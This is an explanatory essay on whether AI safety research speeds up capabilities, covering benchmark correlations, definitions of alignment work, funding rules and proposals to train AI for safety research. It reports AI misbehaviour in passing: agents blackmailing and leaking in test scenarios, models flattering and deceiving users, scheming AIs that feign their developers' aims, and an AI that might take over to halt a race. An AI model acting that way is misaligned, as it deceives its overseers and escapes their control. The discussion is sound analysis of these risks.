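Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The paper also sets out plausible arguments for and against working on most of these topics, but these were a poor guide to the correlations. More capable models did worse on some benchmarks. Their sycophancy scores were usually worse, for example, so a researcher who improves those scores is probably not just making models more capable.

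The choice of score matters because the two measures of calibration can give different results for the same models. Suppose one model always assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time, while another always assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their RMS calibration error is zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. *Safetywashing* accepts that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but considers it highly misleading for comparing different models.

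Because TruthfulQA has an 81.2% correlation with capabilities, a better score is weak evidence that the project on falsehoods has made progress on honesty. The correlation doesn't show that the project advances capabilities. It describes how scores tend to change as developers build more capable models, and a particular method may raise the score in some other way. The correlation is a better reason to doubt that the project is needed, since larger models would probably avoid more misconceptions anyway.

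*Safetywashing* has no figure for the backdoor detector because it left out areas without well-established benchmarks. It isn't obvious what such a figure would measure, since a test of backdoor detection scores the detector, while TruthfulQA scores each language model. Researchers could still test whether backdoors are harder to detect in more capable models, to learn whether the problem is likely to get worse.

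### What have studies of newer models found?

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. A model's rank on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour was more closely related to its rank on capability tests than to its rank on other tests with the same safety label. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. This supports the suspicion that many safety benchmarks partly measure capability, though none of the study's seven safety labels covers truthfulness or backdoors.

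One example is BBQ, a test of bias. It describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Companies often report no other measure of bias when they release a new model.

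Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests did measure something distinct, as did tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format could matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use a language model to mark free-form answers tended to resemble one another, whatever they were meant to measure. A low correlation with capability may therefore reflect only how a benchmark is marked.

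Studies of what models choose to do, rather than what they know, have found weaker links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. Its safety scores had a correlation of about 10% with models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But *Safetywashing* counts LMArena, under its earlier name of Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark, and reports that it had a 62.1% correlation with capability. Researchers evidently disagree about whether such a test measures alignment or capability.

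In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Models' knowledge of academic subjects had a 60% correlation with success at customer-service tasks. Among 21 models, knowledge had a −44% correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −16%, but the data were too noisy to show whether the relationship had really changed.

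The choice of score also affected the correlation with capabilities. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its usual score had a 76% correlation with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 16%. When Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, that second correlation was 85%. They describe their analyses as exploratory. Even with the 26 models in *Safetywashing*, a correlation below about 40% could plausibly be due to chance, and models from the same company are not independent examples.

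### Judging by purpose

People often define capabilities work by its aim, which a researcher can check before running any experiments. In a discussion of how to define alignment research, one participant proposed counting work as alignment if its goals are mainly about making AI aligned, and as capabilities if they are mainly about making AI more capable. By this definition, the backdoor detector is clearly safety research. So is the project on falsehoods, if the researcher wants to stop AI from deceiving people. But a company that wants a more reliable search assistant could run the same experiments and publish the same paper.

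The alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that such a definition makes it impossible to classify a paper without investigating its author. It would also let someone train a frontier model and call it alignment research because the model will be useful for studying safety. He suspected that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. He also worried that funders would favour applicants who profess the right beliefs, although many great discoveries came from people who were simply fascinated by their subject.

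Ngo's example was Chris Olah, whom he credits with doing more for alignment than almost anyone else. Ngo couldn't tell how much of Olah's interpretability work came from concern about AI and how much from curiosity about neural networks. Another participant thought the work was nearly irrelevant to alignment, and that its motivation explained why.

The participant who proposed the definition answered that people usually say what their motives are, and that researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term effects of their work. The definition was meant to encourage people to change what they work on. Grant-makers should still judge whether a proposal would be useful. A researcher whose daily aim is to design a better training run can use the test to recognize that they are doing capabilities work, but a well-meaning safety researcher can't use it to predict how large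 a project's side effects will be.

### Judging by the kind of knowledge

Ngo thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research. He argues that nobody can reliably predict what a discovery will be useful for, and that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. He also thinks most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research but "applications research", which improves performance in some narrow area without making AI more general.

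Ngo also asks whether the research is about a model's average performance or its worst behaviour, which may be very rare, and whether it tries to understand what goes on inside the model or just to improve its behaviour. His scale runs from alignment research, which studies the worst case and the model's internal workings, to capabilities research, which improves average performance by engineering. Much research lies in between. Explaining how training algorithms work, for example, may be good science, but he expects it to be useful mainly for designing better ones.

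The project on falsehoods is near the capabilities end of Ngo's scale if it rewards a model for correct answers to ordinary questions. It is closer to the alignment end if the researcher tries to find out what the model represents as true, and tests the model where it has something to gain by lying. The backdoor detector addresses worst-case behaviour, since a single trigger may cause harm. But people learn little about how models work from a detector that just tries millions of phrases. A detector that finds the mechanism behind the hidden behaviour would be closer to the alignment end.

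That second detector is also more likely to advance capabilities, because someone who can find the mechanism behind bad behaviour may be able to find and strengthen the mechanisms behind useful skills. Another alignment researcher, commenting on Ngo's proposal, agreed that deeper understanding also helps capabilities, but argued that cruder methods are often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. On this view, Ngo's scale helps people choose research that alignment really needs, but it doesn't measure how much sooner that research will bring AGI. Ngo also admits that exactly where each field falls on the scale is subjective.

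### Does commercial value count?

Safety research can make buyers trust AI more without making it more intelligent, and the extra revenue can pay for more powerful models. Hendrycks and his co-author accepted that this could bring danger closer, but thought the effect was very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. They added that the same objection would apply even to talking about the risk of extinction, which draws attention to AI and may attract investment, and they didn't think people should stop talking about it.

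Habryka's argument about RLHF implies that the effect can be large when a safety problem is the main obstacle to a sale. Both projects might remove such an obstacle. Law firms and hospitals have an obvious use for a model that makes fewer false statements, and a bank might refuse to install another company's model without first checking it for backdoors. The backdoor detector could therefore fail this test, although it passes all the others.

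Part of the dispute is over which improvements in a model's usefulness count as advances in capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika include helpfulness and following clear instructions in their list of general capabilities, and point out that search engines, advertisers and translation services also learn from users' preferences. Because users prefer smarter models, training on those preferences can make a model more generally intelligent. They would rather have researchers teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, than about what makes a good summary. Someone using Ngo's categories could reply that better summaries are an application, and bring general AI closer only if the same training improves other skills.

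A strict commercial test would also rule out methods because they are practical. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety features to be cheap, and they see it as a drawback if a method greatly reduces capability or economic value, because companies under competitive pressure may not adopt it. The backdoor detector protects more people if companies want to use it. A researcher who avoids everything companies would pay for will therefore avoid much of the safety research that could make a difference to real systems.

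It seems more sensible to ask what the buyer would have done without the detector. If the bank would have installed the model unchecked, the detector makes the bank safer and adds nothing to sales. If the bank would have refused the model, the detector adds a sale, and its safety benefit also depends on how well it works, because a detector that misses most backdoors would reassure the bank without protecting it. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a false sense of security more a future danger than a present one, since many companies in 2022 had no safety research team.

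### What none of the tests can see

All these tests assess a project on its own, but much of its effect depends on what other people build from it. No test of Anthropic's models would have predicted that the company's work on induction heads would help Stanford researchers design H3. Hendrycks and Mazeika try to allow for this by asking researchers to describe one way their work could speed up general capabilities. Researchers working on the backdoor detector might answer that its method of tracing hidden behaviour could help developers remove faults that limit a model's performance. They could not estimate how likely that is by running another benchmark.

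The other difficulty is that researchers usually judge their own projects. They choose which scores to report, and using a different measure of calibration, or a different way of scoring R-Judge, can make the same work look like safety or like capabilities. They also have reasons to prefer one result. *Safetywashing* mentions scientists who describe capabilities research as safety research to appeal to grant-makers. The paper expresses doubt that good habits alone will prevent this. Early research on whether image recognition survives blurred or damaged pictures used scores that corrected for general ability, but later researchers gradually returned to scores that didn't.

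Honest researchers can also have a stake in the results. Hendrycks, a co-author of *Safetywashing*, helped create two of the benchmarks it evaluates. HarmBench, the set of harmful requests behind the paper's jailbreak results, came out as distinct from capability, while ETHICS did not, and the paper reports both results. A researcher can make self-serving choices harder by naming the safety score and the capability scores before the first experiment, and by letting someone with no stake in the project choose some of them. For effects that no score will capture, it would help to ask a capabilities researcher what they would do with the result.

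## Which kinds of work do people who avoid capabilities research still accept?

Most people who avoid capabilities research still accept some work that might help AI developers. In 2023, Soares asked people to stop pushing the capabilities frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake", and called doing so highly anti-social. But he exempted alignment researchers who advance capabilities as a side effect and regret it. He thinks people must build AGI eventually, but expects everyone to die if they build it before they understand what they are doing.

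He also suggested studying why modern AI systems perform as well as they do. Ideally, people from several organisations would do this together and promise not to use their insights to advance the state of the art until they understood these systems much better.

One reader asked Soares about a harder case. Suppose a plan brings AGI somewhat closer if it fails, but gets people a tenth of the way to aligned AGI if it works. It also has a 20% chance of producing evidence of danger that persuades regulators to act. Soares didn't assess the plan, but said he wasn't asking people to avoid every action that might advance the frontier. He said he would make some of these trade-offs differently from other alignment researchers, but his request wasn't aimed at them.

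Another reader thought such a request was pointless because anyone who read it would decide that their own contribution to capabilities was just a regrettable side effect. Soares had already conceded that some people who really want to do capabilities research will find a way to call it alignment, but he thought it was still worth asking the many people who openly push the frontier. A third reader pointed out that many of them consider faster progress a benefit. They don't need to claim the exemption, but they also have the least reason to do what Soares asks.

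Researchers can test whether they qualify for the exemption by asking if they would give up the capabilities gain when they could get the same safety result without it. Someone who would be disappointed to lose that gain is probably not doing the work only for safety.

Alignment researchers mostly seem to accept an exemption of this kind. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed them in 2024 and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents generally rejected the statement that people should not do alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities. They also wrongly expected their colleagues to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. About two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI, so many must want slower progress and still accept side effects. But almost any research has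 "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so a researcher could reject the statement and still refuse every project with a large side effect.

### How large a side effect is acceptable?

One possible rule is to prefer projects with the highest ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. Christiano rejected this. A project that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities has an infinitely good ratio, but he would rather have ten units of safety and one of capabilities, where a unit is something that takes a similar amount of labour to discover. He preferred to score a project as

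safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI,

where *X* is the harm from a unit of acceleration divided by the benefit of a unit of safety. The larger project scores 10 − *X* and the smaller one scores 1, so the larger one is better if *X* is less than 9. If *X* is between 9 and 10, the larger project still does some good, but less than the smaller one. Above 10, it does more harm than good.

His other guesses imply that *X* is well below 9. He thought a month of capabilities progress did about ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress did good. But if safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of the field, the labour that advances safety by a month would advance capabilities by only 0.01 to 0.1 months, which puts *X* between 0.1 and 1. Someone who thinks a month of capabilities progress does a hundred times as much harm would get an *X* between 1 and 10, and might prefer the smaller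 project. People who accept Soares's argument about serial time would also object to measuring all safety research in the same units, because ten units of research that many people can do side by side may be worth less to them than one unit of slow, sequential research.

Conjecture wanted an overwhelming case for capabilities work, not just a slightly favourable calculation, because such work is well rewarded and any group can do it alone. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* compares arguments for advancing AI with arguments for stealing. Most people accept that theft is occasionally necessary, but they want unusually good evidence from anyone who makes that argument, especially if that person stands to profit.

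A stricter standard can make a harmful project much less likely to go ahead. Suppose ten groups independently estimate the value of the same project, which is really −1, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each group has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the project is worthwhile, so there is an 82% chance that at least one group does and goes ahead. If every group waits for an estimate above 2, that chance falls to about 1%.

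The stricter standard would also stop some good projects, but not many of those that several groups could do. If the project's real value were +1, the chance that at least one group went ahead would still be 82%, but it would be just 16% if only one group could do it. The example assumes that the groups make independent mistakes, which is doubtful in a small field where people read the same arguments.

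Conjecture was mainly writing about people who advance capabilities on purpose. If its standard also applied to all work that advances capabilities as a side effect, it would rule out much of the research that Soares exempts, because few safety projects have an overwhelming case in their favour.

TW123, writing on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can), suggested asking two other questions. Could the research reduce existential risk, after counting any effect on timelines? And do markets, governments and social status reward it too little? The second question matters because a researcher adds little by doing work that companies would have paid someone else to do.

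### What do funders' rules say?

Some funders write similar distinctions into their calls for proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* (2026), part of a call for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, excludes work that mainly makes agents more capable, or generally better at cooperating, without a clear safety motivation. A project is out of scope "regardless of framing" if its main result is a system that does a task better and the safety analysis is secondary or came afterwards.

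The foundation also refuses to fund commercial products. One of its criteria in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is whether a market or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves, which resembles TW123's second question.

An earlier call for safety research used narrower wording, which excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising ordinary performance scores, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A reader pointed out that this wording might not exclude projects that made models more aware of their own situation or produced tools more useful for capabilities than for safety.

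Other funders describe what they want to support. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in research areas chosen with technical advisers. Schmidt Sciences runs a programme, described in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, that supports research to understand, predict and control the risks of frontier systems "while enabling their trustworthy deployment". The strictest critics of safety research object to enabling deployment because they think it brings dangerous systems into use sooner.

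A project funded as AI safety work may still advance capabilities. For example, the Foresight Institute has invited AI safety grant proposals for open-source agents that automate scientific research by reading papers, generating hypotheses and running experiments. Such agents might help safety researchers, but they could also help people build more capable AI.

### Which safety research do people accept?

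Most disagreements about particular kinds of work come down to a few arguments.

| Work | Main reason to accept it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical alignment research | Companies have little immediate use for it | It may not produce results in time |
| Interpretability | People need to understand the systems they build | The same understanding helps developers improve them |
| Robustness and honesty | Models fail and mislead people less often | More reliable models are easier to sell |
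| Evaluations | Companies and governments need to know what models can do | Developers can use a good test as a target |
| Larger models built for study | Some problems may appear only in larger models | Building them advances the frontier directly |
| Products that use existing models | They leave the frontier where it is | They bring revenue to frontier companies |
| Specialised AI, such as climate models | It doesn't make AI more general | New training methods may work elsewhere |
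| Support jobs at frontier companies | The employee doesn't improve the models | The employee helps the company grow |
| Learning machine learning | Safety research needs the skills | Many of the jobs that teach them advance capabilities |

Theoretical research, for example on how a very capable agent would make decisions, raises the fewest objections about capabilities. Every developer can use the same theoretical result, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Donors who fund theory are therefore more likely to add to the total amount of safety research than to replace what companies would have done. Theory could still speed up deployment if it supplied the last thing a company needed to make a nearly general AI safe enough to sell. The more common worry is that theory will take too long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute funded this kind of work early on, but stopped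 because it didn't expect results soon enough, and turned to advocacy.

Soares recommends research into how models work, but such research could also help AI developers. One of his readers compared interpretability tools with the debugging tools that computer graphics programmers use. AI developers mostly improve their models by trial and error, and the reader thought that seeing what a model was computing could speed them up dramatically. Interpretability has so far influenced some model designs, such as H3 and Hyena, though not decisively.

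Christiano disagreed with Hendrycks about robustness and honesty. He pointed out that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, and that a model that confidently says false things is hard to sell, so robustness research that works in practice will have commercial value. He didn't consider this a reason to avoid the research, because safety researchers make progress by solving real problems, and other people will often care about the same problems.

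Hendrycks counted only gains in general capability as a reason for concern. He noted that making image-recognition models harder to fool reduces their accuracy on ordinary photographs. He considered this research acceptable for now, but if it ever became the best way to raise accuracy, he expected capabilities researchers to flood into it and thought safety researchers should then move on to something else.

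Evaluations can be acceptable even when they measure capabilities, because people use the results to decide what is safe. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* invites work on harder tests related to global catastrophic risks, partly because some governance proposals rely on "if-then commitments". Under these, a company agrees to do something specific, such as pausing training, if its system shows a certain ability. The commitments only work if someone can detect that ability. The side effects of an evaluation depend a lot on what it measures. A hard mathematics test like FrontierMath gives developers something to aim for, but few companies would want to advertise a high score on a test of helping people make weapons.

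### Building larger models to study them

Christiano was much more sympathetic to people who refuse to build larger models, even for safety research, than to people who avoid research with smaller side effects on capabilities. He argued that building larger models advances capabilities more, because the researcher is trying to advance them. Most of the apparent value of studying larger models early also comes from making the easy discoveries first, and people could make those just as well later. He saw no similar reason to avoid research with smaller side effects, because a researcher who avoids a topic indefinitely never makes its easy discoveries. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for building larger models unpersuasive, though he thought the question was complicated.

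Soares's wording doesn't clearly cover someone who trains the world's most capable model in order to study it. They could say that they aren't pushing the frontier "for its own sake", but they would still be doing it directly and on purpose, so they can't easily call it a side effect. Christiano's argument handles this case better because its test is whether the research could wait.

Work on small models raises much less concern. A student who trains one from scratch to watch how it learns isn't advancing frontier capabilities, and can learn a lot that way.

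### Products, specialised systems and unrelated engineering

A job seeker who read Soares's request asked where he should draw the line. He mentioned writing user interfaces at OpenAI, running infrastructure for a less advanced AI company, working for a hedge fund that invests in AI, building products that bring OpenAI revenue, and doing ordinary engineering at Google. A commenter advised him that applying existing AI was acceptable because the danger lies in advancing the frontier, but that support jobs at companies advancing it were not acceptable.

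These two kinds of work are more closely connected than that advice suggests, because a company that builds a travel-booking service on a frontier model pays the model's developer, who can spend the money on a better model. Christiano guessed that about $10 billion of extra investment, if it lasted only one year, would bring AGI less than a week closer. At that rate, if a company paid the developer $10 million, AGI would come at most ten minutes closer, even if the developer invested all of it. That is comparable to the 16 minutes calculated earlier for a year of an average capabilities researcher's work. If 20 people built the service, each would be responsible for at most half a minute.

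An interface designer at the frontier company who increases its revenue by $10 million does about as much as all 20 of them, though most designers probably have a much smaller effect. Asking how much money a job brings to frontier development would make more sense than treating all applications as harmless and all support jobs as harmful.

People who avoid capabilities research can more easily accept work on specialised AI, such as climate models, because a better rainfall forecast doesn't help a model plan or reason about other things. But a method developed for one application can be useful in others. If a climate researcher publishes a way to train any large neural network with less compute, the work advances general capabilities.

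Engineering unrelated to AI has the weakest link to the frontier, even at a company such as Google that also builds frontier models. The engineer may increase profits that pay for AI, but so do many people at chip-makers, cloud providers and advertising firms. A rule against all such work would exclude a large part of the technology industry while delaying AI very little. A hedge fund that buys existing shares has an even less direct effect because the money goes to the previous owner, although a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later.

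### Support and safety jobs at frontier companies

80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on major global problems. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen complained that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic with little connection to safety. One was an IT support job at OpenAI looking after Mac computers, the office network and audio-visual equipment. Anthropic was hiring a product manager to build prototypes quickly and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to find good ways for customers to use its models. Ellen thought these jobs helped the companies grow, and that applicants received no warning about the race they were in.

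80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs Ellen had complained about, a software engineering position at OpenAI, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. It kept most of the others. It has also defended listing information security jobs at OpenAI. Even a reckless company wants to keep its models from leaking to competitors, and 80,000 Hours thinks the world is safer if the company succeeds. Security is probably the easiest support job at a frontier company to justify, because its benefit doesn't depend on trusting the company's leaders. Good security may also protect the company's lead and profits, but a stolen model could help several other developers at once.

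Ellen had doubts about safety jobs at these companies too. A safety team that can't keep up with the company's growth may have almost no real influence, while still helping the company look responsible, recruit idealistic engineers and avoid stricter regulation. He would welcome employees who limited the systems to more specific purposes. Engineers in other industries normally decide who will use a machine, and where, before they try to make it safe, whereas AI companies want to sell general-purpose systems to everyone.

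A commenter gave several reasons for taking even a ceremonial safety job. Safety researchers can learn what a company is doing and use that knowledge later. Capabilities researchers may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. The company's internal politics could change. Employees can also record their objections or expose reckless behaviour. Ellen agreed that whistle-blowing could justify these jobs, but doubted that many people would blow the whistle. Someone who takes a safety job for this reason should decide beforehand what would make them speak out, because colleagues and salary will make it harder to decide later.

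### Learning machine learning

One common reason AI Impacts lists for not trying to slow AI is that capabilities research teaches people so much on the way to alignment work that they shouldn't avoid it. This argument is somewhat persuasive for beginners, because a year of average work brings AGI only minutes closer.

People reading Soares's request also complained that the alternatives were poor, because students can't usually take a degree in technical alignment and the most closely related jobs make the problem worse. One reader suggested that safety organisations should hire as many good engineers as possible, just to keep them out of capabilities work. Another replied that this would encourage people to get hired by threatening to join capabilities teams. The first reader proposed paying them slightly less than other employers do.

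A beginner can learn a lot without taking a capabilities job, for example by reproducing published experiments, adapting small open models or building applications. Doing these things won't teach someone to manage the huge training runs that only a few companies can afford. The case for learning at a frontier company is therefore strongest for someone who knows which safety project they want to do and which skill it requires, and it weakens each year they stay after learning that skill.

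### Can safety research itself do harm?

Some critics object to much safety research even when it doesn't make models more capable. For example, a company can't sell a household robot that occasionally kills babies. If safety researchers correct this fault, the company can sell the robot, and may then build a more powerful one with faults that nobody recognises in time. In a 2024 discussion, a critic argued that researchers were fixing the obvious failures of existing systems for the benefit of developers, with the result that later failures would be too hard for people to understand.

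Whether safety research does harm in this way depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose a system has a probability *r*₀ of causing a catastrophe if the company releases it. Research lowers this to *r*₁ and persuades the company to go ahead. Without the research, the company would have released the system anyway with probability *q*. If we consider only the risk from this system, the research helps if

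*q* > *r*₁ / *r*₀.

If research reduces the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 4%, it helps as long as *q*, the chance that the company would have released the system anyway, is above 20%. If it corrects the visible faults but reduces the risk only from 20% to 18%, *q* must be above 90% for the research to help. Company leaders may also accept more risk than is good for everyone, because not all the harm from a catastrophe would fall on them. But if one company holds back a system this year, a competitor may release a similar one next year, which makes *q* higher.

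Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that research on "legible" safety problems is the most likely to do harm. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow a system's release until it is solved. They may allow a release despite an "illegible" problem because they don't notice or understand it. Solving legible problems therefore brings release closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

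Dai had long wanted more philosophers in alignment, yet he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on it. The idea came to him while he was trying to understand why. He concluded that he wanted philosophers to work on illegible problems, and above all to make those problems legible. Making them legible would be almost as good as solving them, because leaders would then hold back. The idea also implies that work on a problem can become harmful once leaders understand that problem, if they still don't understand others.

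Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back. One noted that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another said that people with the right incentives are very good at not noticing obvious problems. One contract doesn't show that safety problems never delay a release. But if leaders often ignore legible problems, *q* is high and solving those problems mostly makes the world safer.

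Dai also considered a reply, based on Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to align current models before they can solve less legible problems in later ones. He questioned how closely the two tasks are connected, and suggested looking for even less legible problems. In the 2024 discussion, someone made a similar case for working on easier problems first, observing that the controllers that keep machines stable were invented before engineers had to land rockets on barges.

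Another reader mostly agreed with Dai, but distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the argument against capabilities research has the same form, since a dangerous AI also does no harm until someone deploys it or fails to secure it. The reader thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing. But the difference is smaller for a theoretical advance that others would have to turn into a system. A researcher who refuses that kind of work because of what others will do with it can't dismiss Dai's argument just because it concerns safety research.

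One of Dai's critics thought the fear of advancing capabilities scares researchers away from new and concrete ideas about alignment, and that the lost progress on hard problems outweighs the benefit of slowing AI. Someone else suspected that advances in harmful capabilities still outweighed the missed opportunities, but admitted that this would be hard to study objectively. One difficulty is that researchers rarely publish the ideas they were afraid to pursue.

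## Is it acceptable to make AI better at the skills that safety research needs?

Soares exempted researchers who regret advancing capabilities as a side effect of alignment work. Some safety researchers now want to advance certain capabilities on purpose. They expect AI to eventually do much of the safety research, and they worry that it will learn to build more powerful AI before it can reason well about the dangers. Current models are much better at programming, where a computer can check the result, than at judging a philosophical argument or a plan for governing AI.

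This proposal applies differential technological development to individual abilities of an AI system. It needs a stronger defence than ordinary safety research because its direct aim is to make AI more capable.

### Which skills, and what for?

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a developer that must quickly hand nearly all safety work to AI. The AIs would align their own successors, deal with threats from other AI projects and make the strategic decisions, and people could no longer check most of what the AIs did. Greenblatt and Stastny would much rather have more time, but they want a plan in case they don't get it.

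They would hand over only to AIs slightly more capable than the job requires. They think more capable AIs are more likely to scheme, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while working against them. But an AI can be very good at programming and still too poor at messy conceptual questions to be trusted with the job. The developer would then have to make it more capable in general until its weakest skill was good enough. Training that skill directly might avoid the need to raise its general capability.

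Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to become able to fully automate safety work earlier relative to when it reaches more dangerous abilities. Suppose AI could take over safety work in 36 months and would reach a dangerous level in 40. If a project brings the first date forward by six months and the second by two, the gap grows from four months to eight, but everyone else has two months less before AI becomes dangerous. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, but they are wary of making AI more useful in general, which they say would clearly speed up AI progress.

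Wei Dai used to focus on making AI better at philosophy, so that aligned AIs could help people align the next generation. He now suspects this is too hard. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he suggests improving AI's grasp of high-level strategy instead. A strategically competent AI might realise it is too dangerous for AI systems to keep building better versions of themselves, and might help people organise a pause. Dai thinks strategy may be easier to teach than philosophy because the goal is clearer and developers already know how to train simpler kinds of planning.

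He prefers this to AIs that refuse capabilities research on their own initiative, since companies could probably train such refusals away. But he recommends it only to people who are fairly confident that AIs of roughly human ability will be aligned, because being better at strategy would help misaligned AIs take over.

One reader replied that many people already understand why building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. An AI with that power might be able to stop the race only by taking over. Another possibility raised in the comments was that companies would train their AIs to underestimate the risk.

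A third project, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues' *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), has gone furthest in practice. It defines conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions with little empirical evidence and no answer that anyone can practically verify, so people have to rely on argument. The team, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, thinks that whether people deal with AI risks in time depends heavily on how early AI can help with such questions, relative to when it acquires high-risk capabilities.

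The project grew out of an interest in acausal cooperation, or cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can reason about each other's choices. Nguyen, a team member, wrote in a progress update that conceptual research was "differentially useful" for safety compared with capabilities research. The update described trying to improve models through elicitation, which draws out abilities they already have. The project's page on the funding site Manifund also mentions fine-tuning, which changes the model itself.

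Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting dangerous AI abilities while supporting useful ones. The ability that most worries Forethought is AI research, including chip design, because AI that fully automated it could improve extremely fast. Only an international project could do very large training runs aimed at that ability or at others that could cause a catastrophe, such as engineering pathogens. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase agreements to speed up "artificial wisdom", such as tools for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding treaties that benefit all sides.

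A reader asked how to draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. The proposal compares this to financial fraud, which governments can punish even though the law can't list every form in advance. Forethought also admits that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. An individual researcher faces the same problem without an inspector to help. A new method for teaching a model to forecast may be useful to every AI company, even if it was developed for a diplomatic tool that seems far from the frontier.

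### Are these skills really separate from capabilities?

Critics doubt that anyone can make AI better at the skills safety research needs without also making it better at capabilities research. AI is bad at safety research partly because it has poor judgement, handles vague problems badly and becomes unreliable without feedback on whether it is right. These weaknesses also hold back capabilities research. Someone running an AI laboratory has to choose between half-formed ideas and notice when a promising result is misleading, long before a benchmark can settle the matter. Philosophy is probably less useful for this than forecasting or strategy, but a model may not be able to become good at philosophy without getting better at reasoning about vague problems in general.

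A method developed for narrow training may still apply more widely. Developers who learn how to get good philosophical arguments from a model could try the same technique on research plans, much as they turned chain-of-thought prompting into a way of training models to reason.

Any acceleration also leaves less time to win political support for a pause. Better AI might help people lobby for one, but most AI companies don't want a pause, and they would have the best models and the most computing power.

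Some people defend these projects by saying that an outsider is unlikely to advance capabilities when companies are already spending billions on them. The critics point out that it is hard to believe all of the following at once:

- Outsiders can make real progress on the chosen skill.
- The skill overlaps with what AI research needs.
- Companies have already found all the easy improvements in capabilities.

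If the first two are true, the project is an easy improvement that companies missed. All three claims can be true only if little of the progress carries over to AI research. If a project gives AI six months' worth of progress in conceptual reasoning and 5% of that carries over, the dangerous abilities arrive about nine days sooner. If half carries over, they arrive three months sooner, and the claim that outsiders can't affect capabilities is plainly false.

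Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to work hard on skills that they can measure quickly and sell, and to neglect good judgement in areas with little feedback. Outsiders might therefore find easy gains in judgement but not in those skills. But companies also want AI that can run a research programme, so they have a strong incentive to adopt any technique that improves its research judgement.

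### Is skill the obstacle, or trust?

Critics of differential acceleration think alignment is the bottleneck, because an AI that does safety research must be trustworthy as well as skilled. Models still flatter users and sometimes deceive them, and nobody can reliably prevent this. The critics expect more capable models to gain the missing skills anyway, but think they may not become trustworthy. If they are right, alignment research would do at least as much to make it safe to hand safety research over to AI, usually with smaller side effects.

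Greenblatt and Stastny's assessment partly supports this. They set scheming aside for most of their discussion, but think it would account for most of the remaining risk at a careful developer with months to spare. By default, they expect slightly more of the risk to come from AIs that are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent than from scheming. Better skills would reduce some of that risk. They could also reduce scheming indirectly, because a developer that needs a certain level of conceptual ability could get it from a weaker and probably more trustworthy model.

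That indirect benefit depends on the developer choosing the weaker model. A company that hands over on a fixed date, or trains the largest model it can, would end up with a model that is just as powerful and also better at strategy. If a company never hands over, progress will still be limited by how fast people can check the AI's work, so better conceptual reasoning will do less good. In both cases, the added skill may mostly make a misaligned AI more dangerous.

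Supporters reply that scheming also requires other abilities, such as reasoning without leaving a visible trace, so making an AI better at philosophy only partly improves its ability to scheme. But an AI might have aims that conflict with people's without having noticed the conflict. Better reasoning about its own goals could lead such an AI to notice it and start scheming.

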